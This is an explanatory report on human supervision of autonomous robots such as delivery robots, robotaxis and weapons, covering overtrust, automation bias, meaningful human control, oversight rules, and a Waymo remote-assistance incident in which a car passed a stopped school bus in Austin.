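# Human supervision of autonomous robots: its effect on overtrust and the organisational feedback it needs

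## What supervising a robot means, and what overtrust is

Human supervision of an autonomous robot means giving a person, the supervisor, the job of approving, watching or assisting a machine that can otherwise act by itself. Companies supervise driverless taxis and delivery robots this way, and armed forces supervise weapons. The supervisor may stand beside the robot or sit in an office in another city. Overtrust means underestimating how likely the robot is to fail, how bad the failure would be, or both. A supervisor can limit the damage from other people's overtrust by stepping in when the robot goes wrong. But a supervisor can also overtrust the robot, and so can a pedestrian who assumes that somebody is watching it, or a manager who reads that nobody had to step in last month.

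### One road crossing, three arrangements

Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) describes how the company's delivery robots, which are cooler-sized boxes on wheels, cross roads. They cross only at points that Starship has already mapped. Their sensors can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, and if a vehicle approaches, the robots wait, or reverse if they have already set off. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres in about six and a half seconds, and a robot at walking pace needs five or six seconds to cross a two-lane road seven metres wide. A person who helps the robot has to do so within those few seconds or beforehand.

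Suppose first that the company runs the crossing with a human in the loop, meaning that the robot does not take a given action until a person approves or decides it. The robot stops at the kerb and sends a request. The supervisor sees live video from its cameras and decides whether and when it crosses. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot stays on the pavement, so a dropped connection or a distracted supervisor causes a delay but rarely hurts anyone.

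With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The supervisor decides only whether to interrupt, and if they do nothing, the robot carries on. Interrupting late may be worse than not interrupting, since it can leave the robot standing in a traffic lane. The Spoon's *watch as serves sidewalk robot completes a delivery with level 4 autonomy* describes this kind of supervision. The robot, made by the American company Serve Robotics, could finish the trip without a human driver, but the driver chose to step in at a crosswalk light.

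The company can also do without a live supervisor. Then nobody sees the crossing as it happens or can stop it. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco Robotics designed its latest model to run without the remote drivers the company had relied on before. Coco still uses human workers alongside sensors to track congested areas, but that is a different job from watching a robot cross a road.

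A remote supervisor can intervene in two ways. In remote assistance, the supervisor gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that continues to drive itself. For example, the supervisor confirms that a parked van ahead is not about to move, and the robot's software plans the path around it. In remote driving, the supervisor directly steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. The City of Boston describes remote driving when it tells residents that a remote operator, looking through the device's cameras, may control a delivery robot.

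### Where the terms come from

The idea of supervising a robot is older than delivery robots and comes partly from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off jobs alone. Murky video and signal delays made it hard to steer every movement by hand. Sheridan's answer was supervisory control, in which a computer at the remote end handles the fast adjustments for a while, and a person sets its task, monitors its progress and takes over when necessary.

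An experimental system that T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT in those years shows the division of labour between operator and robot. The operator programmed an arm to unscrew a nut by gripping it, turning it half a circle and pulling. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated the turn. Otherwise, the program ended and returned control to the operator, who could also interrupt it at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

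Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later made widely known in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The right-hand column below applies each level to the robot at the kerb.

| Level | What the computer does | At the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator steers the robot across |
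| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every mapped crossing nearby |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the two quietest |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends one; the operator still drives |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot waits for a "go" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A countdown runs, then the robot crosses |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot crosses and a notice appears |
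| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator can look the crossing up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the software so determines | An alert appears only if the software detects trouble |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The robot crosses and no operator can affect it |

At level 5, the human is in the loop. Level 6 is one form of human on the loop, and level 7 is another if the person is watching and has a working stop button. The scale doesn't specify whether either condition is met. From level 7 upwards, it ranks systems by how much the person finds out, but knowing about a crossing is of little use to a person who cannot stop it.

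The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are common today largely because of the debate on autonomous weapons. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a person must start the attack (in the loop), can abort it (on the loop) or plays no part in it (out of the loop). Her categories depend on whether a person decided to use force, whereas Sheridan asked which division of labour got the job done.

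Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write about software agents, but their history of the phrase "human in the loop" also applies to robots. They find three traditions behind it. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, it is a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, a person whose responses are used to train the system. A supervisor at a delivery company may well do all three jobs with the same click, so a company that says it keeps a human in the loop could mean any of them. Laws now require human oversight of some systems, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

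### Why one robot can be in several arrangements at once

The terms describe a person's relation to an action, so more than one can apply to the same robot. A company might let its robots travel along pavements with someone watching, require approval at unmarked crossings, and have a remote driver take over when a wheel sticks. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly divided automation into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the kerb, software may detect all the vehicles while a person decides whether to cross. That decision then depends on what the software detected, unless the person also looks at the raw video.

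Supervision arrangements also change over time. In 2020, Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery app Baemin, had delivery robots at a housing complex in Suwon. According to the company's *Baemin Introduces an Outdoor Delivery Robot* (2020), the robots stopped at busy crosswalks, and the complex's video surveillance system allowed real-time control. By December 2026 the company had more than 20 robots around one shop in Seoul. Operators there used to watch every robot continuously. According to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026), the monitoring system now gives operators a task only when a robot needs intervention, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from a previous limit of two or three.

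"Oversee" can cover more than one arrangement there. If a robot crosses a road without raising a task, the operator may not have looked at it, and by the definitions above that crossing had no live supervisor. If the robot raises a task and waits, it has a human in the loop. The arrangement therefore depends on the software detecting its own difficulties, and a failure it does not detect may not be reported to anyone. Companies' descriptions often leave the operator's role unclear. Serve Robotics refers to trained remote operators who are "available to step in", which would fit people on call. Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides* refers to supervisors who watch deliveries from a distance, which is a human on the loop.

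### Trust, reliance and three ways of going wrong

The most common definition of trust in automation comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving tasks to the machine. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing overreliance as the behavioural consequence of too much trust.

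A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. Suppose the robot's software misses an approaching vehicle once in 100,000 crossings in dry daylight and once in 1,000 in heavy rain after dark. The supervisor has spent the summer overseeing the robot on dry afternoons. Tonight it is raining, the robot is at the kerb, and her screen shows the software's assessment and the raw video.

Trust is her expectation that the robot will cross safely, and reliance is letting it cross without looking. She overtrusts the robot if she still thinks the chance of a miss is one in 100,000, or if she has the chance right but thinks the worst outcome is a spilled lunch, when a cyclist could swerve into traffic. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant, so she is complacent if she glances at one crossing in fifty on a night when she should check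 them all. Automation bias is following an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. She shows it if she can see a van on the video but approves the crossing because the verdict reads "clear", or if she doesn't press the stop button because no alarm has sounded.

Her trust would be calibrated if it matched what the robot can actually do in the situation at hand. If she based it on an accurate estimate of the robot's average performance over the whole year, she would still be far too confident tonight. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises the usual view that too little trust (undertrust) reduces efficiency, while too much (overtrust) compromises safety.

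These states often occur together, but not always. A supervisor with 20 robots may know precisely how risky a wet crossing is and still let a robot handle it alone because she is busy with another one. She is relying on the robot without overtrusting it, so teaching her about its limits would not help. A missed failure is not always a sign of complacency either, since someone who checks as often as the risk justifies will still miss a few. There is experimental evidence that people can trust a robot less without relying on it less. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Salem and others in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. Participants judged the robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but complied about as willingly as before. Similarly, people in a staged fire followed a robot that had already made mistakes.

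This creates a measurement problem. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in much the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a system's predictions. Figures from companies that run robots have a similar weakness. Baemin's robots covered 99.2 percent of their distance without intervention, and interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original level. Better robots would produce those numbers, but so would supervisors who had stopped looking or software that failed to raise tasks. The robots probably did improve, since deliveries became faster while the average trip grew longer, but an intervention rate doesn't show how often people should have stepped in and didn't.

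### What researchers disagree about

This report uses the definition of overtrust that Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard gave in 2018. A person overtrusts a robot when they underestimate the chance that it will fail, the loss if it does, or both. By this definition, someone who underestimates the chance of failure but overestimates the loss still overtrusts the robot, even though the two errors can cancel out and the person may check it about as often as they should.

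Aroyo and colleagues give a different definition in an article based on a half-day online workshop, held in September 2020 with 25 participants from fields including law, philosophy and robotics. The participants found it hard to agree on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust. They settled on situations where people expect more of a robot than it can deliver, and they considered reliance essential. By that definition, a supervisor who knows exactly how often a robot fails but misjudges the harm has arguably not overtrusted it, and neither has someone who expects too much of a robot but never acts on that belief. The two-part definition seems better for supervision, because supervisors are there precisely to catch rare failures with grave outcomes.

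Automation bias also lacks a settled definition. Aroyo and colleagues describe it as thinking that technology is more capable than it really is, which makes it hard to distinguish from overtrust. The narrower meaning is easier to test, because we can check whether the van was on the video. Aroyo and colleagues separate complacency from overtrust more clearly, treating complacency as a lapse in vigilance and overtrust as an active assumption that the system can do more than it can. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) still finds no consensus on what trust between people and robots is.

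The workshop produced a research agenda with six items: a shared definition of overtrust across disciplines; research on deception by autonomous systems; research on the habit of treating robots as if they were human; a map of the settings in which overtrust arises and who is responsible in each; an analysis of liability rules; and education that helps users recognise misplaced trust. These are a small group's priorities rather than research findings. None of the items is specifically about live supervision, though the question of who is responsible is closely related.

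### Four questions about supervision

Whether supervision reduces overtrust or only moves it elsewhere is too broad a question to answer at once. The crossing suggests a way to divide it.

1. Does supervision catch errors? The supervisor has to notice the van, understand that the robot's software has missed it, and act within a few seconds.
2. Does it keep the supervisor's own trust calibrated? Hundreds of uneventful crossings are evidence that the robot is good, but they may say little about a wet night.
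3. What does it do to other people's trust? Starship tells drivers that they need not wait for a robot at a zebra crossing, so a driver who follows this advice relies on the robot to hold back. The driver may rely on it more readily if they believe that a person is watching.
4. Does it give the organisation evidence that corrects its trust? Suppose the van brakes hard and stops a metre short. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and unless someone records it the manager sees one more successful delivery. A fleet review, the scheduled human examination of a sample of the records of many robots after the event, might find it. The organisation then needs a feedback loop: the path from an observed failure to a change in the robot, its limits or its supervision, and to a check that the change worked. Woowa Brothers already updates its robots' maps with data from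 daily deliveries, such as new construction work. Closing the loop would also mean checking that robots using the new map get into less trouble.

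## Why people are kept in charge of robots

Companies, lawmakers and armies have different reasons for putting a person in charge of a robot, and they often don't state them. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found that policymakers who require a person in an automated system rarely specify what that person should do. Unless the job is specified, nobody can check whether the person is doing it. The paper lists nine possible roles, and the right-hand column below applies each one to a delivery robot.

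| Role | What the person is there to do | With a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong, ill-fitting or biased decisions | Spots a van the software missed |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | Halts the fleet after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Explains why a robot blocked a ramp |
| Dignitary | Show respect to the people affected | Listens to the wheelchair user it blocked |
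| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | Signs for each crossing |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Appears in the permit application |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Approves crossings one at a time |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Keeps a courier employed |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Tells a customer how to open the lid |

One person can fill several roles, but being good at one doesn't make them useful in another. An employee who approves crossings one at a time slows the fleet down, which may be intended but is a problem when a robot is standing in a traffic lane. The employee who explains the blocked ramp may have no button to stop the robot. Some roles have nothing to do with safety. Crootof and colleagues point out that keeping human truck drivers to protect their jobs could lead to more accidents.

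### Catching the robot's mistakes

The most familiar argument for supervision is that robots make mistakes and people can correct them. This assumes that the person can tell a wrong decision from a right one, does not share the robot's blind spots, and prevents more harm with good corrections than they cause with needless ones.

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, in some cases without human review, and to begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those involving a human reviewer. The reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of human review.

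Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can provide the oversight that such policies require. He compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people accept bad recommendations and override good ones. London police officers judged face-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite error, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. Explaining the algorithm's output did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

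Green's evidence comes from government decisions about people, and some of it concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A robot's supervisor, by contrast, can see whether a van is there. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) cite more encouraging studies in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. In some, operators caught automated errors, and in others, showing people a system's mistakes during training helped them spot such mistakes later.

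Whether corrections do more good than harm depends partly on how reliable the robot is. The hypothetical robot misses a vehicle once in 1,000 crossings on wet nights and once in 100,000 on dry days. If its supervisor catches 90 percent of the misses and needlessly interrupts 1 percent of the safe crossings, then in 100,000 wet-night crossings she catches 90 misses and makes 999 needless interruptions, about 11 for each miss she catches. In 100,000 dry-day crossings she catches about one miss and makes about 1,000 needless interruptions. Her supervision may still be worthwhile on dry days if an interruption only keeps the robot waiting at the kerb. If it strands the robot in the road, she could make those crossings more dangerous. A more reliable robot therefore needs a supervisor who is more accurate or whose mistakes do little harm.

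### Handling what nobody planned for

A second argument is that people cope with the unfamiliar better than robots do. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a driver who steers around a kangaroo at night despite never having seen one, whereas software can fail after a small change in its surroundings. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list that gave routine work to machines and improvisation to people.

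Crootof and colleagues call this way of dividing work a trap, because adding a person to a machine creates a new system with its own ways of failing. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain had a new navigation system that was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was so small that the two helmsmen missed it. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had distrusted a faulty machine and taken over, as a human backstop is supposed to do.

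The argument also assumes that the person will still have the skill to handle an unusual case when it arises. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the worse prepared the operator is for the cases the system can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who oversee software agents. They recommend that organisations rotate overseers and set aside work that maintains their skills.

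Practice can preserve a skill but cannot prepare anyone for every surprise. A company can also reduce the number of surprises. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) suggest giving automated vehicles separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. Supervisors would then have to intervene less often.

### Deciding whether to use force

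The argument for keeping people in charge of weapons rests on moral judgement. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, to keep the harm proportionate and to use force only when militarily necessary. Critics of autonomous weapons say that robots cannot make these judgements as a person can. Some, including the Holy See, hold that a machine should never control whether a human being lives or dies, however capable it is.

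The first claim depends on the state of the technology. If a machine one day made these distinctions more reliably than soldiers do, the argument would favour the machine. The second claim would still hold, but it may not persuade people who don't already share the principle. Both claims also assume that the person exercises judgement rather than pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

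Supporters of human control disagree about when a person has to make the judgement. Peter Asaro and others want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can exercise enough control earlier, by following NATO's targeting procedures when they decide where and how to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control at a distance and in advance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to understand the weapon's range and accuracy, how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

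### Meaningful human control

These writers want what is usually called meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a campaigning organisation. They find no universally accepted definition. One of the most influential accounts, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, sets two necessary conditions.

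The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results alone don't prove this, because tracking also depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A delivery robot that had learned to stop for headlights rather than for vehicles could fail in the same way. It might have a perfect record at night and still roll out in front of an unlit van at noon.

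The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, even though everyone means well. In this case, the commanders' overtrust creates the gap in responsibility.

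By this standard, a robot can be under meaningful human control without anyone watching it, and even constant watching doesn't guarantee such control. Control doesn't guarantee good conduct either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it, and is guilty for that reason. The account's main weakness is that it leaves designers to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the robot must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept both conditions may disagree about whether a given robot meets them.

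### Having somebody to hold responsible

Another reason to keep a person in charge is that somebody should answer for any harm a robot causes. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they could have prevented the harm. Crootof and colleagues say a person might legitimately be responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

In practice, people get blamed for failures they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

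One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported a human error. The operators had made one, but the designers had left out the gauge, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Her argument rests on a few famous accidents, so it shows how blame can shift to the operator but not how often it does. But the McCain collision fits the pattern. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

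The obvious reply is that blame should fall on whoever had control, anywhere in the organisation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves him unable to act in an emergency. He bears some responsibility if he could have checked the system before the flight and didn't, but the responsibility passes to its designers if they made such a check impossible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that British and EU law should take account of what each arrangement actually lets the human do, since many failures are outside that person's control.

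Supervisors' sense of responsibility depends on having a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI aid left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The aid always left the correct action available until the last emergency, when every action led to a crash.

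People who could select only one action chose better and faster in the first nine emergencies, but they felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They did not hold the developer more responsible instead. Cutting the choice from six actions to two made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how responsible people felt. This was a simulation without real consequences, and it measured how responsible people felt rather than how responsible they were. Still, it suggests that two reasons for having a supervisor conflict, because the design that prevented the most crashes did so by removing the supervisor's judgement, which also took away much of their sense of responsibility for the outcome.

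### Making the robot acceptable

People may also accept a robot more readily if a person is involved in its decisions. That person can explain why the robot blocked a ramp, listen to a complaint and change the route. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved.

A person's presence can win acceptance for a system even if that person can't do anything, which is Green's main criticism. He argues that oversight rules give policymakers and the public a false sense of security about flawed algorithms, and shift blame from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. He says that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

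Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. His evidence doesn't cover robots, but his reasoning applies to them too. Suppose a city allows delivery robots because operators watch them, but the operators can't react in time. The city has then accepted a risk it believes it has removed, which is overtrust by the regulator.

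A defender of supervision can reply that this objection is to untested supervisors. Green would partly agree, since he does not want governments just to drop human oversight and rely on the algorithm. But many current policies assume that the person helps, and Green would require the agency to prove this first.

### What a supervisor needs, and what two seconds allow

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so on this account a supervisor with too little power to be blamed for an outcome also can't provide effective oversight. Time and competence matter in their account through their effect on these four conditions, but for robots it helps to check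 them separately.

Suppose a supervisor is watching one robot cross a road when a van comes round the corner, two seconds away. If the video reaches her 0.3 seconds late and her command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot, she has 1.5 seconds, minus the time the robot needs to stop, to see the van, understand that the robot hasn't reacted, choose a response and press a button.

- **Power.** She has a stop button, but stopping helps only if the robot is not yet in the van's path. If it is already there, she needs a way to move it clear. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no relevant difference a pseudo-option.
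- **Information.** She may know enough if she was already looking at the right part of the road. If an alarm has just called her over from another robot, she has to work out where this one is and what it is doing, and the time will probably run out first.
- **Time.** A second and a half may be enough for a rehearsed reaction. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflex as a controlled action, as when a worker slams the stop button on a factory robot about to injure somebody. It is not enough to weigh up two bad options.
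- **Competence.** Practice can make the reaction faster and more reliable, provided that she has practised for this kind of failure.
- **The will to act.** She may want to stop the robot but hesitate if every needless stop means a written report. Sterz and colleagues suggest that such a duty could discourage people from overriding a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, adds that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

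Two seconds might be enough for a prepared supervisor to catch a simple error, but not to understand a new kind of situation or make a moral judgement. It would usually be unfair to blame her for failing. The people who decided to run the robot in that weather, and how many robots she would watch, had much longer to think. If she is to do more than react quickly, she needs a say in those decisions too.

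### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about enabling people to correct systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act excludes military systems, and Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars, which come under EU vehicle law.

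Providers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, for example in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

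The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a narrower rule for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless machines in warehouses and on building sites. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely and alerts them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. This is a resilience role. The regulation defines supervision as non-permanent, so nobody has to watch all the time. As with Baemin's robots, the protection depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong.

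US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023 and still current policy in spring 2026, requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They can exercise this judgement by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon, so a person need not approve each target. This is closer to Roorda's position than to Asaro's. The directive also requires realistic testing, training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

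None of these rules sets a minimum time for a person to react. A manufacturer could give the supervisor in the two-second example a clear screen, good training and a working stop button, and still leave her too little time to react.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

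## When the robot stops and asks a person

A supervisor with two seconds to act can do little more than react. She has more time if the robot stops in a safe place and asks for help before it goes on. Most American driverless-vehicle companies rely on such requests for remote assistance.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how their vehicles get help from people, and he later published their replies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told him that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. A request therefore puts a human in the loop only if the car waits for the answer.

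### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern and the car needs information about which lane they close.

Before the robot asks a person for help, its software has to detect that its reading of the scene is unreliable. Waymo's cars request help in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when they could confidently proceed. But software that misreads a scene with high confidence won't request help. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions no requests for help in these cases. The software would not have made any if it had classified the closed lanes as open.

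Next, the software generates a question. Waymo's questions are mostly specific, so that an agent can answer them within seconds, but a specific question can also be leading. "Which lane do these cones close?" presumes that the cones close a lane. If workers have merely left them by the kerb, a hurried agent may pick a lane anyway. Narrow questions work well when the software has correctly identified the problem, as the aid in the drone simulation by Faas and colleagues did until the final emergency.

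The agent then sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which she can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car perceives. The 3D picture comes from the same software that needed help, so if the software has missed a worker with a stop sign, the worker won't be in the picture. A parked truck may block the cameras. Unless she rewinds the video, she doesn't know what happened on the street before the request.

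The network accounts for little of the time a robot waits for an answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises the overseas figure and finds that average delays at other companies reached at least 300 milliseconds. But Waymo's average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". A car moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in a five-second wait, and a delay of 250 milliseconds each way accounts for less than 3 of those metres. Most of the rest comes from the time the agent needs to look and think.

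The wait for an answer grows when many cars send requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars are designed to treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo's explanation that the spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some answers. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, and an event that leads one car to request help may well lead others nearby to do the same.

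The agent can also give a wrong answer, since she may misread the video or not know the local traffic rule. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, which conflict when the situation is unclear and watching another ten seconds of video would make it clear. After a mistake, Waymo withdraws the agent's certification until she has retrained.

Finally, the car accepts or rejects the answer. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. The car could do this because it could detect the cyclist itself. This check is much weaker when the car has asked about a fact its software can't establish, because it then has little to compare the answer with.

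### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The road has no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used video to reconstruct what happened next. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars passed the bus after the Waymo had stopped. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove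 past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody crashed, so this was at most a near miss.

The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer, but the wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus, and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is something else or that its lights are off, and the car receives the same answer in either case. Two separate questions would have made the agent look for the stop arms specifically. If anything, the prompt suggested a "Yes", so it wasn't leading in the usual sense. But agents may get into the habit of answering "No" if most of the buses they are asked about turn out to be parked. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing and assumed that the road was open.

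Markey's office used the case to ask whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and Waymo allows foreign licences only for agents in the Philippines. A slow connection would matter only if the signals had changed just before the agent answered, and the NTSB describes no such change.

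The office's other criticism is stronger. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car correctly stopped and then left after a person gave it a wrong answer. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left, while the wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus. Waymo could require stronger evidence for a "No", such as a reply from another agent or a few seconds in which the car's own cameras detect no stop arm.

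Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since added an incident of 25 March to its inquiry. In early September the agency still listed the cause of the January incident as undetermined. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it will probably not appear before 2027. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA is examining whether a software fix for the wider school-bus problem worked.

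### Advice or remote driving

Waymo's agents can tell a car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The car's software still steers and brakes. Tesla's remote staff can also give advice, but as a last resort they may drive the car themselves. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, an operator can take over only at 2 miles an hour (3 km/h) or less and cannot exceed 10 miles an hour (16 km/h). Tesla's system also checks the connection and the state of the vehicle before it accepts commands.

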